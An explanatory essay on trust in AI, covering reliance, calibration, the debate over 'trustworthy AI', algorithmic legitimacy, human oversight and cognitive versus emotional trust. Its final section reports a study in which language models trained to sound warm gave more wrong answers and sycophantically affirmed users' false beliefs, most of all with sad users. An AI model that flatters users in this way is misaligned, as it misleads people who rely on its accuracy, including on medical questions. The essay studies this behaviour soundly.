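# Trust in AI systems: whether people can understand, question and regulate the algorithms in use

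## What does it mean to trust an AI system?

Computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers all study trust in artificial intelligence (AI). They ask when people are willing to depend on AI systems, whether the systems deserve it, and who is responsible for the harm when they fail. In *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2024) counted 1,156 articles since 2000 that measured people's trust in AI, and noted that researchers' concepts of trust vary enough that their findings are hard to compare.

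A loan application shows how many things "trust" can mean. A plumber asks his bank for €12,000 to replace a van. A machine-learning model, software that uses statistical patterns found in past borrowers' records, converts his income, debts and payment history into a score. The score falls below the bank's approval threshold. A loan officer reviews the file and has to decide whether to follow the score.

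Four parties have a stake in that score, and they stand to lose different things. The officer is the system's user, and the applicant is the decision subject, the person about whom the system decides. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) discuss the same kind of case in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* and point out that the officer risks a borrower who defaults, whereas the applicant risks an undeserved refusal or a higher interest rate. The applicant does not operate the model and usually cannot opt out of it. The third party is the overseer, whose job at the bank is to monitor the model and step in to reduce the risk of harm; in a small branch the officer may have to do this herself. The fourth is the public. Most of its members have not applied for a loan, but they live with the lending that such models produce and can vote for or against rules on it.

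In *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022) sorted the literature by who does the trusting and found that it focuses mainly on users. That emphasis is lopsided, because the people who use a model and the people it affects can reasonably disagree about it. If a lending model errs mostly by turning away good borrowers, the bank loses some interest, but a plumber who is turned away loses his van and perhaps his business. In *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence*, Dwork and Minow name this divergence of interests, between the people a tool affects and the people who design it, as a source of distrust in AI.

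### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is the willingness to depend on someone or something whose failure could harm you. It can rest on feelings, evidence, or both. Jacovi and colleagues argue that the question of trust does not arise when the user risks nothing, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. They reviewed seven text datasets that researchers use to study explainable models and found that only two or three involved both real effort and real consequences for errors.

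Relying on an AI system means acting on its output, whatever one feels or believes about the system. An officer whose manager queries every override may follow the score without trusting it. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), described this gap between reliance and trust among shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food on the shelves of their local shop. They may have nowhere else to go, so they keep buying there and count on the new security guards to deter poisoners. They still rely on their fellow customers to leave the food alone, but they no longer trust them. According to earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people may likewise accept AI advice despite reservations about the system. The plumber's position is odder, because he bears the result of the bank's reliance on the score.

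Trustworthiness means the qualities of a system, and of those who run it, that justify trust in them. People can trust a system more or less than is justified. Staff may leave a sound model unused because they dislike it, or accept a bad one because its interface is attractive. Jacovi and colleagues mention a clinical tool whose interface could raise doctors' confidence without significantly raising their accuracy.

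### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how well the system performs on the task at hand. If a credit model judges salaried applicants well but self-employed applicants poorly, a loan officer with calibrated trust relies on it for salaried applicants and checks it closely for self-employed ones.

Suppose the model recommends yes or no on 100 applications, and is right on 80 and wrong on 20. Two officers, A and B, review the same files, and each follows the model 80 times and rejects its recommendation 20 times.

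| | Officer follows the model | Officer rejects the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (80 files) | Appropriate reliance: A 76, B 64 | Underreliance: A 4, B 16 |
| Model wrong (20 files) | Overreliance: A 4, B 16 | Appropriate rejection: A 16, B 4 |

Overreliance is following a system when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Officer A makes each mistake four times and ends with 92 correct decisions, more than the 80 the model would have reached alone. Officer B makes each mistake 16 times and ends with 68, so the bank would have done better with the model alone. Both officers relied on the model equally often, and they might well report the same level of trust in a survey. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies and concluded that ratings of trust do not necessarily show whether people can tell correct advice from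 incorrect advice and act on the difference.

When officer A follows a correct recommendation, the table doesn't show whether it changed her mind or she had reached the same answer by herself. To tell these cases apart, most of the studies in the review had participants decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. But 20 of the 22 studies used novices, so they are weak evidence about loan officers. Real lending is also harder to assess, because unless the bank sometimes lends against the model's advice, it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, and many wrong refusals go undetected.

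Trust can also match performance by luck. Jacovi and colleagues therefore call trust "warranted" only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They suggest testing this by measuring how much users trust a model, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. If trust stays the same, it was not based on the model's quality. For example, an officer who trusts a model because she likes its dashboard will keep trusting it after its performance declines.

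### The dispute over betrayal

All of this applies the word "trust" to both people and software, which some philosophers think is a mistake. Their case goes back to Baier, who distinguished trust from reliance by what a person counts on. We can rely on other people's habits, fears or self-interest, but trusting them means counting on their good will. It therefore also means accepting that they could show ill will or a lack of good will, though we don't expect them to. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his regular habits to tell the time, so if he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them but would not have betrayed them.

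Mark Ryan applied this distinction to AI policy in *In AI We Trust* (2020). He criticised the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines called for "trustworthy AI" and applied the adjective to the technology as well as to the organisations around it. Ryan identifies five elements in philosophers' accounts of trust: confidence that the other party will do something, belief in its competence, vulnerability to what it does, the possibility of betrayal, and some view of its motives. He argues that AI can meet the first three conditions but not those of betrayal and motive, because it feels no good will towards anyone and cannot bear moral responsibility for what it does.

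Some theories treat trust as a rational forecast of behaviour and ignore motive, and AI could be trusted under them. Ryan denies that such a forecast amounts to trust. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his conduct and plan around it, but it would be strange to say that they trust him. By the same reasoning, people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, and Ryan wants policymakers to say "reliable AI" or just "AI". *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) argues similarly that robots can disappoint their users by malfunctioning but cannot betray them.

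Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) give the best-known defence of the phrase "trustworthy AI" in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*. They start from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European expert group but called its guiding idea "conceptual nonsense". As they set out the objection, nothing is trustworthy unless it has the right motives, good will or a sense of moral obligation, and AI systems have none of these. AI systems therefore can't be trustworthy or untrustworthy, just as a number can't have a colour.

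Zanotti and colleagues accept that current systems lack motives and obligations, but they reject the assumption that trust in a machine must copy trust in a person. They want to keep the word "trust" because reliability leaves out fairness, transparency and room for human control, which all bear on whether anyone should depend on a system. Good test results don't establish any of these. Software that detects skin cancer has matched or beaten doctors in tests, yet some of these algorithms do significantly worse on dark skin, and it is virtually impossible to reconstruct how such software reached a diagnosis. Zanotti and colleagues therefore propose separate notions of trust for people and AI, with a common core. Both require reliability and an ethical guarantee for someone who is vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome.

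The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Ryan, like Zanotti and colleagues, wants AI that does no harm, but he places the ethical duties with the organisations that build and use it, while they place some of the guarantee in the properties of the system. Zanotti and colleagues are right that the plumber needs more from a credit model than reliability. But the model has no obligations to him. If it treats self-employed applicants fairly for years and then stops, the guarantee depends entirely on what some person does about it.

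Jacovi and colleagues think "reliance" is the wrong word for users' attitude to AI, because people attribute intentions to it, however mistakenly. They tie trust to a "contract", an explicit or implicit statement of what the system will do. A person trusts a model with respect to a contract if she believes it can behave as the contract specifies and accepts the risk that it may not. An officer can therefore trust a model on one contract, such as "accurate for salaried applicants", and distrust it on another, such as "no discrimination by race".

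The idea of a contract clarifies what it could mean to trust a model's accuracy. A credit model might be right half the time overall, no better than a coin toss, but right more often for some groups of applicants than for others. A loan officer who knows only the average should ignore the model, but once an explanation shows her which groups it handles well, she can sensibly rely on it for those. *Trust in AI* (2022) develops the contract into a score that estimates how likely a model is to meet a stated contract, given the evidence about its behaviour.

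A contract normally binds someone, however, which raises Baier's problem again. Jacovi and colleagues took the idea partly from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, for whom trusting someone means believing that she has a commitment and relying on her to meet it. A credit model has no commitments. Jacovi and colleagues partly concede this when they write that the word "contract" implies an obligation on the AI developer. The argument has continued as AI systems have become more fluent. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, follow Hawley's account and connect honesty with trust rather than mere reliance. They conclude that standards of honesty apply only to AI systems that are appropriate to treat as persons.

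### The people behind the score

If machines cannot betray anyone, the plumber's trust has to go to the bank, the firm that built the model, and the authorities that supervise them. In Ryan's example of an eBay auction, buyers rely on the website and its algorithms to work, and they trust the company to protect them from fraud. When people trust a model because they trust its developer, Jacovi and colleagues likewise class this as trust between people "by proxy".

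This matters most when something goes wrong. Learning systems can behave in ways their makers did not foresee, and the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody then has enough control to take responsibility. Ryan answers that companies already have a duty to ensure that their products do no harm, and he accepts that this duty may make them slower and more cautious. If a fault in a self-driving car's software causes a crash, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to blame the car's autonomy. A bank makes the same excuse when it tells the plumber "the model refused you".

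*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) warns that the drive to design trustworthy artefacts moves trust away from human actors and can obscure their moral responsibility. It recommends speaking instead of trust in relationships that AI mediates. People will probably keep talking about "trusting an AI system", but this does little harm as long as the phrase includes trusting those who run it.

The public's trust also depends on more than software. Knowles and colleagues distinguish trust in the technology, in the organisation that deploys it, and in structures such as laws and sanctions. They link public anxiety about AI to a perception that those who deploy it operate without restraint, and making a credit model more accurate would do little to change that perception.

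Many researchers and regulators hold that an AI system deserves trust only if people can understand, question and regulate it, and that healthy distrust makes more sense if they can't. People can understand a system if they can find out what it does and why it produced a particular result. They can question it if they can challenge a decision and get a different one if it was wrong. They can regulate it if they and their institutions can set limits on it, and change or stop it when it does harm. For example, a plumber scored by a bank's model can't tell the bank's intentions from his score, but he can learn whether the bank lets anyone examine, dispute and correct what the model does.

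## Why might trustworthy AI depend on what people can do?

The view that AI deserves trust only if people can understand, question and regulate it rests on an argument about correcting mistakes. It has four steps:

1. Any AI system will sometimes give a wrong result, and people will sometimes use it against the interests of those it affects.
2. Trust in the system is justified only if somebody notices these cases and corrects them.
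3. Noticing and correcting them takes people who understand enough to recognise a problem, have the standing to raise it and have the power to change the outcome.
4. An AI system's trustworthiness is therefore partly a property of the people and institutions around it.

Ryan argued that we should place our trust in people because machines have no motives. The argument from correction supports a similar conclusion but doesn't depend on what machines are. It would apply even to a machine with good will, since well-meaning agents make mistakes too.

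Hardly anyone disputes step 1. Even Durán (2025), who defends the main rival view in *Beyond transparency*, accepts that reliable algorithms sometimes compute wrong results. He also describes a case that illustrates step 3, in which faulty software in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly or included a backup mechanism to stop a software fault from becoming a catastrophe. The machine displayed error messages, but they were cryptic, and nobody had properly trained the operators to interpret them.

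The argument depends mostly on step 2, which is too strong as worded. If a music app recommends a dull song, nobody needs to correct the mistake. A system that failed once in ten million uses might deserve trust even if nobody caught the failure. The step is far more plausible when errors are serious, repeat themselves and fall on someone other than the user, as they do in credit scoring. A model that underrates self-employed applicants does so in every branch, whereas forty loan officers with different prejudices would make different mistakes.

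Step 3 does not require every applicant to understand the model. The plumber may be the only person who knows that the bank has his income wrong, and a manager may be the only one who can reopen his file. The bank can correct the error as long as his complaint reaches the manager and she has to answer it.

### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill asks what evidence people need to place their trust well, rather than how to get them to trust more. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, and trusting her more would not have helped them, because they needed somebody to check her degree.

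In a lecture published online by the University of Cambridge, O'Neill starts from the premise that nobody can guarantee that everyone will keep trust. People need trust because all guarantees are incomplete, and they would not need it if they had proof. Even elaborate measures to make people keep their word ultimately depend on trusting someone, so she sees no complete answer to the question of who guards the guardians.

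This supports the argument from correction but also limits it. If the bank hires an auditor, the plumber has one more party to trust, and he gains only if he has better evidence about the auditor than about the model. Checks can also be clumsy. In *Onora O'Neill*, an interview in Times Higher Education, O'Neill said that 40 years of building up accountability and regulation had not always been done intelligently, and gave universities as a clear example.

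### Legitimacy when the results are good

*The Threat of Algocracy*, by the legal scholar John Danaher, argues that it could be wrong to govern people with an algorithm even if it made public decisions better than officials do. Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of governance in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part, even if humans still supervise. His concern is opacity, meaning that humans may be unable to understand the grounds for a decision, and he sets aside the more familiar worry about secret data collection.

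The argument turns on legitimacy, the property that public decision-making must have if it is to coerce people rightfully. Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. If only results counted, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever that made its verdicts more accurate. If only procedure counted, a respectful process that plainly led to bad decisions would be acceptable. From there he reasons as follows:

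1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. Such reliance is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

He adapts this from the philosopher David Estlund's argument against "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Estlund holds that even if some group does know best, its authority is legitimate only if it can justify its procedures in terms other citizens can understand.

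Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigned each incoming item to any shelf with room, so unrelated products sat side by side. The workers knew that the purpose was efficiency, but they could not find items without the software. He fears that public administration could gradually come to depend on software in the same way, through purchases that are each sensible on their own.

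Danaher argues that people whom the state coerces must be able to scrutinise the factors behind its choices, though not in extremely fine detail, so a rough idea of the system is not enough. Suppose a tax authority uses an algorithm to choose whom to audit, and it selects a plumber. If he knows only that the algorithm looks for likely evaders, he has nothing to dispute. If he learns that it treats large cash deposits as a warning sign, he can point out that many of his customers pay in cash.

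Danaher thinks designers could in principle build systems open to this kind of scrutiny, but he expects three obstacles. Companies and agencies protect their algorithms with secrecy laws. Machine-learning systems generate their own rules, which even their programmers may not be able to interpret. And each new algorithm joins many others, written by different teams, so no single person can easily follow the whole.

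He also concedes that algorithms already predict better than human experts in some fields and can search tax records when agencies lack staff. They may also be fairer than officials with unconscious biases, if their designers don't build in the same biases. He therefore doubts that people should simply resist such systems, and weighs the loss of understanding against these benefits.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that opacity undermines legitimacy only when government violates the public's rights or its own obligations as a result. He adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by these obligations in the relevant sense, so critics of algocracy need a new argument. The first point is persuasive, but the second matters less as long as officials choose the algorithm and act on its output. If a tax authority owes a plumber a reason for auditing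 him, it still owes him one when it uses software to select him.

Danaher's argument covers coercive public decisions, so it applies less directly to the bank. A plumber can go to another lender, but he can't choose another tax authority. Switching helps him little, though, if the other lenders use the same model.

### The insurer's certified score

A private company can give people a different reason for caution. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) imagine a system that estimates a person's future risk of many illnesses. Independent agencies have certified that it meets various requirements. A health insurer uses this estimate to raise a customer's premium or refuse her cover. Paaßen and colleagues argue that she may be justified in distrusting the system despite its certificate, and suggest three possible reasons.

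The insurer earns more if the score overstates a customer's risk. Paaßen and colleagues argue that this incentive can justify distrust even if the company overcharges no one. The customer can't tell whether her insurer is honest. A certificate describes the version the agencies tested, but the insurer decides when to change the model and how to turn scores into prices.

She also knows too little about how the score works. If it counts an old prescription as a sign of chronic illness, she can't correct the mistake unless she learns of it.

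Her last reason is that a machine should perhaps never make such a high-stakes decision, and accuracy tests can't address that objection. She could also say that sick people should perhaps never be charged more. In that case, greater accuracy would make things worse for her, because a perfectly accurate score would identify her as expensive with certainty.

Paaßen and colleagues call the customer's attitude healthy distrust, a justified and careful stance towards a use of AI that may conflict with one's interests. She distrusts the insurer's use of the score, but she need not distrust the software everywhere. She could sensibly welcome the same score from a doctor who used it to plan her check-ups.

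They also borrow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk, which people take through their own decisions, and danger, which comes from outside. An insurer that adopts the system takes a risk, while its customers face a danger. For Luhmann, only risk calls for trust, so it would be meaningless to expect the people subject to the AI's decisions to trust it. That conclusion is too strong for customers who can choose among insurers, but it fits those who have one offer or none.

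Paaßen and colleagues discuss several harms of distrust. It can delay useful systems and, as psychologists have found in work on misinformation, make people disbelieve correct information. Nobody can doubt everything, so people who distrust one thing have to trust something else, such as a doctor's own experience of a diagnosis. Whether their distrust is healthy depends on what they trust instead. Many people lack the knowledge or time to find a sound basis for distrust, and those who have one may be unable to act on it. For example, an applicant for welfare may have to accept a system's result whatever she thinks of it.

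They answer that past cases of discrimination and surveillance justify some delay while people learn about a proposed use and debate it. That is convincing for the insurer's score, but less so for a system that finds cancers doctors miss, because the delay harms patients' health.

### Reliability without insight

People take medicines and board aircraft without being able to explain how they work. Durán's "computational reliabilism" extends this kind of trust to algorithms. It holds that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, where a reliable algorithm is one that gives true outputs most of the time. The person doesn't have to trace how the algorithm reached a particular answer.

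A good track record is not enough for Durán, who looks for a lasting tendency to get things right. He lists three types of evidence for it:

| Type of evidence | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Technical performance | Data handling, testing, error rates, success of similar methods in the past |
| Scientific practice | Use of established theories and concepts, and of experts in the field |
| Social scrutiny | Debate, replication, acceptance or rejection by scientists and the public |

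One writer compares the algorithm to a microscope. Scientists believe what they see through a microscope because it was built on the laws of optics, trained observers use it, and other scientists can reject a poor observation.

Durán gives a good example of why insight may not help. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using more than 1,850 ID photos. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than chance, so the original result did not seem to be an artifact of the method.

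Opening up this network might show that it relied on the curve of the mouth or the distance between the eyes. That would explain the classification but give no reason to believe that a man with such a mouth is a criminal. Durán instead rejects the network because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, which it did not take into account. He also doubts that it would be as accurate on a larger and more diverse set of photos.

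Durán and Pozzi add that transparency can lead to a regress. To explain a complex model, researchers often use a second program that approximates its behaviour. But the second program may be biased or leave out something important, so researchers need a reason to trust it, and a third program would raise the same doubt. At some point they have to accept a program as reliable without explaining it, which is what reliabilists recommend in the first place.

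This is a serious challenge to equating trustworthiness with explanation, but a much weaker one to the argument from correction. Two of Durán's three types of evidence consist largely of people using their knowledge and objecting to each other's results. Durán and Pozzi's best example of success also involves correction. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that it could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team then advised caution for that group. The warning was based on what doctors knew about the drug, and nobody had to reconstruct the algorithm's search to make it.

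### Trustworthiness as doing the job

Durán explains when to believe an output, while Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, explain what makes the system itself trustworthy. Their account doesn't require the system to have good will or a conscience. They hold that anything trustworthy has a strong disposition to meet its obligations, and that an AI system's obligations come from its functions. A heart ought to pump blood because that is its function, and a diagnostic system ought to find tumours for the same kind of reason.

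In their account, some of a thing's functions come from its designer's intentions, and others come from its history, when earlier versions did something useful and people kept making it for that reason. If the two conflict, the historical function takes priority. For example, a cancer-detection system deliberately designed not to recognise common tumours would do everything its designer intended but still be untrustworthy, because people keep making such systems to detect tumours.

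The account explains why a given property belongs on a checklist for trustworthy AI, which official checklists leave unexplained. Simion and Kelp think a credit-scoring system plausibly has an obligation to be explainable, because people need to know why the bank rejected their mortgage application before they can improve their score. A diagnostic system does not need to explain much to patients, because they could not follow a complicated diagnosis.

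Critics argued that if the function of YouTube's recommender system is to keep people watching, it could fulfil that function perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, and would then count as fully trustworthy. Kelp and Simion (2024) accept much of this in their reply, *Trustworthy AI*. They say the system would be trustworthy at keeping people watching, just as a gang member who promptly carries out a killing is a trustworthy gang member. In their view, moral norms bear on whether people should use or change the system, but not on how trustworthy it is.

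The reply is consistent, but it doesn't help the plumber much. Lenders keep using credit models because the models reduce their losses, and they would do so even if no applicant ever received an explanation. That history gives little reason to think that explaining a refusal is part of the model's function. The obligation to explain seems to come from what the bank owes its applicants. If the model is trustworthy in Kelp and Simion's sense, the bank can expect it to perform its function, but the plumber still has to ask whether he should accept that function.

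Song (2023), another critic, argues in *Network of AI and trustworthy* that trustworthiness belongs to the whole network of people and machines. It requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. Kelp and Simion object that a network can inflict systemic injustice, such as racism, even if every person in it means well and every machine is reliable. They are right, and this shows why step 3 requires more than decent staff. Someone outside the network's daily routine has to be able to notice the injustice and make the others respond.

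### Who vouches for the process?

Somebody has to establish that a system is reliable, and the party with the best access to it often profits from a good result. Durán himself warns that developers can manufacture high accuracy fairly easily by choosing convenient data and adjusting the model's settings. Durán and Pozzi worry about a "tyranny of the few", in which a few available indicators dominate the assessment because the others are missing. A buyer who sees only an average accuracy figure faces this problem.

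Medicines avoid the problem, but this takes work. Durán and Pozzi describe an approval process that involves clinical trials, scientific debate, replication where possible and independent testing by authorities such as the US Food and Drug Administration. A patient can take a drug without understanding it because other people examined it and could have kept it off the market. The comparison therefore supports Durán's view that individual users need not understand what they use. It also supports the argument from correction, because somebody had to be able to examine the drug and block it.

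Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States by his account, although reports suggest that many claims for it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' best judgement. Durán also accepts that persistent failures make a once reliable algorithm unreliable, but somebody has to count the failures and decide when there are too many.

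Even a reliable system can fail one person badly. Durán and Pozzi imagine a medical AI with a good overall record that classifies a cancer patient as healthy. The system remains reliable by the reliabilist standard, and they ask whether doctors may keep relying on it. The doctors may well be entitled to, but the patient needs a second test, and the system's record on other people can't replace it.

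Accuracy does not resolve some complaints about an algorithm's purpose or fairness. When an algorithm assigned grades to British school-leavers in 2020, many people said it had got them wrong. Lewis, Marsh and Pitt think it almost certainly did exactly what people had specified, with the data it had. Blaming the algorithm diverted attention from the people who had decided what it should do. More reliable software would have carried out the same policy more faithfully, so a student who objected to the policy needed someone with the power to change it.

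### When the human check fails

The reliabilist can reply that if algorithms must be shown to be reliable, so must the people who check them. There is strong evidence that human overseers often miss a system's errors, and a poor check can be worse than none. Suppose a credit model decides 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks them all, corrects 10 of the errors, and wrongly overturns 19 (2%) of the 950 correct decisions. The bank now has 59 wrong decisions instead of 50, all of them approved by a human reviewer.

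So having a human check a system isn't enough to justify trusting it. Step 3 already implies this, because it requires people who can notice and correct errors. If nobody can, then by this argument the system does not deserve trust, even if its owner employs many reviewers. Danaher makes a related point about systems that people cannot interpret, where a person may stay "in the loop" and still be ill-equipped to second-guess the output.

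That conclusion has to account for auditors as well as reviewers of single cases. The reviewer in the example sees one file at a time and may never discover that the model underrates the self-employed. An auditor who compares thousands of files could discover it, and the bank could then repair the model for all self-employed applicants. Software can do much of the comparing, but people still have to decide whether a difference between groups is unfair. Somebody also has to check the software, which raises O'Neill's question about the guardians again. In response, the legal scholar Johann Laux proposes building distrust into the institutions of oversight.

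In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, Purves, Sturm and Madock offer a standard that draws on both sides. They treat AI as part of a larger institution and limit their account to systems that help decide whether a person qualifies for a benefit or harm, such as the plumber's loan or the insurer's premium. A system of this kind is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responsive to the morally important facts of the situation, and open to the public about the evidence for both. The competence requirement matches what Durán and Simion and Kelp ask for. Responsiveness gives the plumber's complaint some weight, and public evidence lets him judge whether the bank takes complaints seriously. An insurer that met this standard would probably publish the accuracy of its risk score, the number of customers who disputed it, and the number whose premiums it then reduced.

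## How do feelings and evidence each shape trust in AI?

Trust can be objective, meaning that it rests on evidence about competence and reliability, or emotional, meaning that it rests on feelings such as comfort, warmth or attachment. Psychologists usually call these cognitive and affective trust. A customer deciding whether his bank takes complaints seriously shows objective trust if he goes by how many refusals it reversed last year, and emotional trust if he goes by how friendly its chatbot was when he complained. Objective trust can still be mistaken, for example if the bank's figure leaves out every customer who gave up halfway through the complaints form.

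### From colleagues to chatbots

McAllister (1995), in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, drew this distinction in a study of 194 managers and professionals. He called trust cognition-based when it comes from beliefs about a colleague's reliability, and affect-based when it comes from the care and concern two people show each other. In a questionnaire, he asked respondents whether a colleague's track record gave them any reason to doubt that person's competence, and whether they could talk freely to that person about difficulties at work.

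People can easily have trust based on evidence without trust based on feelings, or the reverse. Many would let a brusque accountant do their taxes but wouldn't tell him about their divorce. This fits the workplace research in *Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions*, which found that strong cognition-based trust could mostly make up for weak affect-based trust when people considered relying on someone, but not when they considered confiding in them.

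Researchers have studied cognition-based trust far more, and *The Routledge Companion to Trust* describes affect-based trust as in a sense a "minority perspective". Researchers also disagree about how to measure affect-based trust. According to Psych Safety's summary of McAllister's paper, a critical review and meta-analysis by Legood and colleagues (2023) advised against using his definitions and scales for it, because they don't separate the two bases adequately. For example, someone who agrees that a colleague would listen to her problems is reporting a belief about his behaviour, which she may have formed from evidence.

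Glikson and Woolley applied the distinction to machines in *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a review of empirical research. They linked cognitive trust to features such as a system's reliability and transparency, and emotional trust especially to its human-likeness. This changed the concept of emotional trust, because McAllister's affect-based trust involved mutual care, whereas with a chatbot the care may come only from the user.

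Studies of AI typically measure trust based on evidence and trust based on feelings with separate sets of statements, which users rate from 1 to 7. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) used five statements about an AI financial adviser's credibility and competence and five about its warmth and goodwill. Among its 1,256 participants, the two scores shared about 20% of their variation. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found about 60% shared variation in an experiment with 407 participants, so the two scales can be much harder to tell apart in some settings than in others.

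The scores record what people think of a system but reveal little about why. A user may rate an adviser as highly competent because she likes its face, and her rating will still count as cognitive trust. To find out why people trust a system, researchers can use the test Jacovi and colleagues suggested and vary the system's warmth as well as its competence.

### How evidence turns into trust

Nobody can observe trustworthiness directly. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, compare the problem to judging a stranger's personality. We see colourful clothes, hear a lot of talking and conclude that the person is an extravert. In the same way, users infer how trustworthy a system is from cues, which can be anything from an error rate to a company logo. The Trustworthiness Assessment Model sets out four conditions for getting this right. For a loan officer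 with a new credit model, they would work like this:

1. **Relevance:** The cue must go together with actual trustworthiness. The model's error rate on self-employed applicants does, but the popularity of the vendor's brand hardly does.
2. **Availability:** The officer must be able to get the cue. She can't if the vendor publishes only an overall accuracy figure.
3. **Detection:** She must notice it. She may not if the error rates sit behind a faint link and she has four minutes per file.
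4. **Utilisation:** She must interpret the cue correctly and give it the right weight.

If any of these conditions fails, her trust may not match how trustworthy the system is. Even attentive users find the last condition hard to meet. Schlicker and colleagues cite experiments in which a few personal experiences with a system influenced lay people more than large-scale test results, and others in which early errors damaged trust more than later ones. An officer who sees the model fail twice in her first week may therefore distrust it for months.

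The right amount of trust also depends on who is relying on the system. A novice may do better with a diagnostic system that is 85% accurate, while an expert might need one that is 95% accurate to improve on her own judgement. A skin-cancer detector might be 95% accurate on light skin and 80% on dark skin, so if two patients both require 90%, only the patient with light skin should trust it.

Most people lack the time or expertise to test an AI system, so they rely on certificates, reviews and colleagues' opinions. These second-hand cues are risky because each reflects the standards of whoever produced it. A manager may recommend a credit model because it cuts costs, and an applicant may take her enthusiasm as a sign that the model is fair. Errors can also pass from one source to the next. If a developer gives a certifier only one measure of performance, the certifier's label can't reflect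 the others.

Schlicker and colleagues propose a framework but do not test it, and it is more useful for locating a failure than for predicting its size. Human-likeness is one of their examples of a cue that may fail the relevance condition, because designers can give any system a human manner regardless of its abilities. Users still often take that manner as a sign of trustworthiness.

### Models trained to sound warm

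A chatbot's warm manner may mislead people about how much to trust it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models to sound warmer and then counted their mistakes. The models were Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o, which come from four developers and vary greatly in size.

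Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 chatbot answers to sound warmer, with instructions to keep their meaning and factual content. They then trained each model further on the rewritten answers. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer than the originals.

The original and warm models then answered the same questions on four tasks. Three tasks, with 500 questions each, covered general knowledge, common falsehoods and medicine. The fourth used 125 questions to test whether a model would promote conspiracy theories. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human judgements.

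The original models gave wrong answers 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. Training them to be warmer raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study, most models' answers dismiss the myth that coughing stops a heart attack, but a warm model's answer might call coughing "an interesting response" that can sometimes provide relief.

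Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the questions. Each remark expressed an emotion, showed closeness or deference to the model, or stated a wrong answer as the user's own belief. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
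| The question and deference to the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the gap by 60%, while anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief, a form of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. The paper's abstract gives error rates 10 to 30 points higher, well above most of these averages, so the figures in the table are a safer guide to the typical effect.

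Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers had to show that warmth was responsible. They retrained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the answers rewritten in a cold style: direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below. They made fewer errors than the warm models in all conditions, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them. The warm answers were also shorter, but this explained little of the gap, which was still 7 points after the researchers adjusted for length.

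A buyer could easily miss the problem because the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests about as often. Only the smallest model did notably worse on the knowledge test, losing 8.6 points. In the Trustworthiness Assessment Model's terms, the published scores look like relevant cues, but they don't show how the model will answer a sad user who has the facts wrong.

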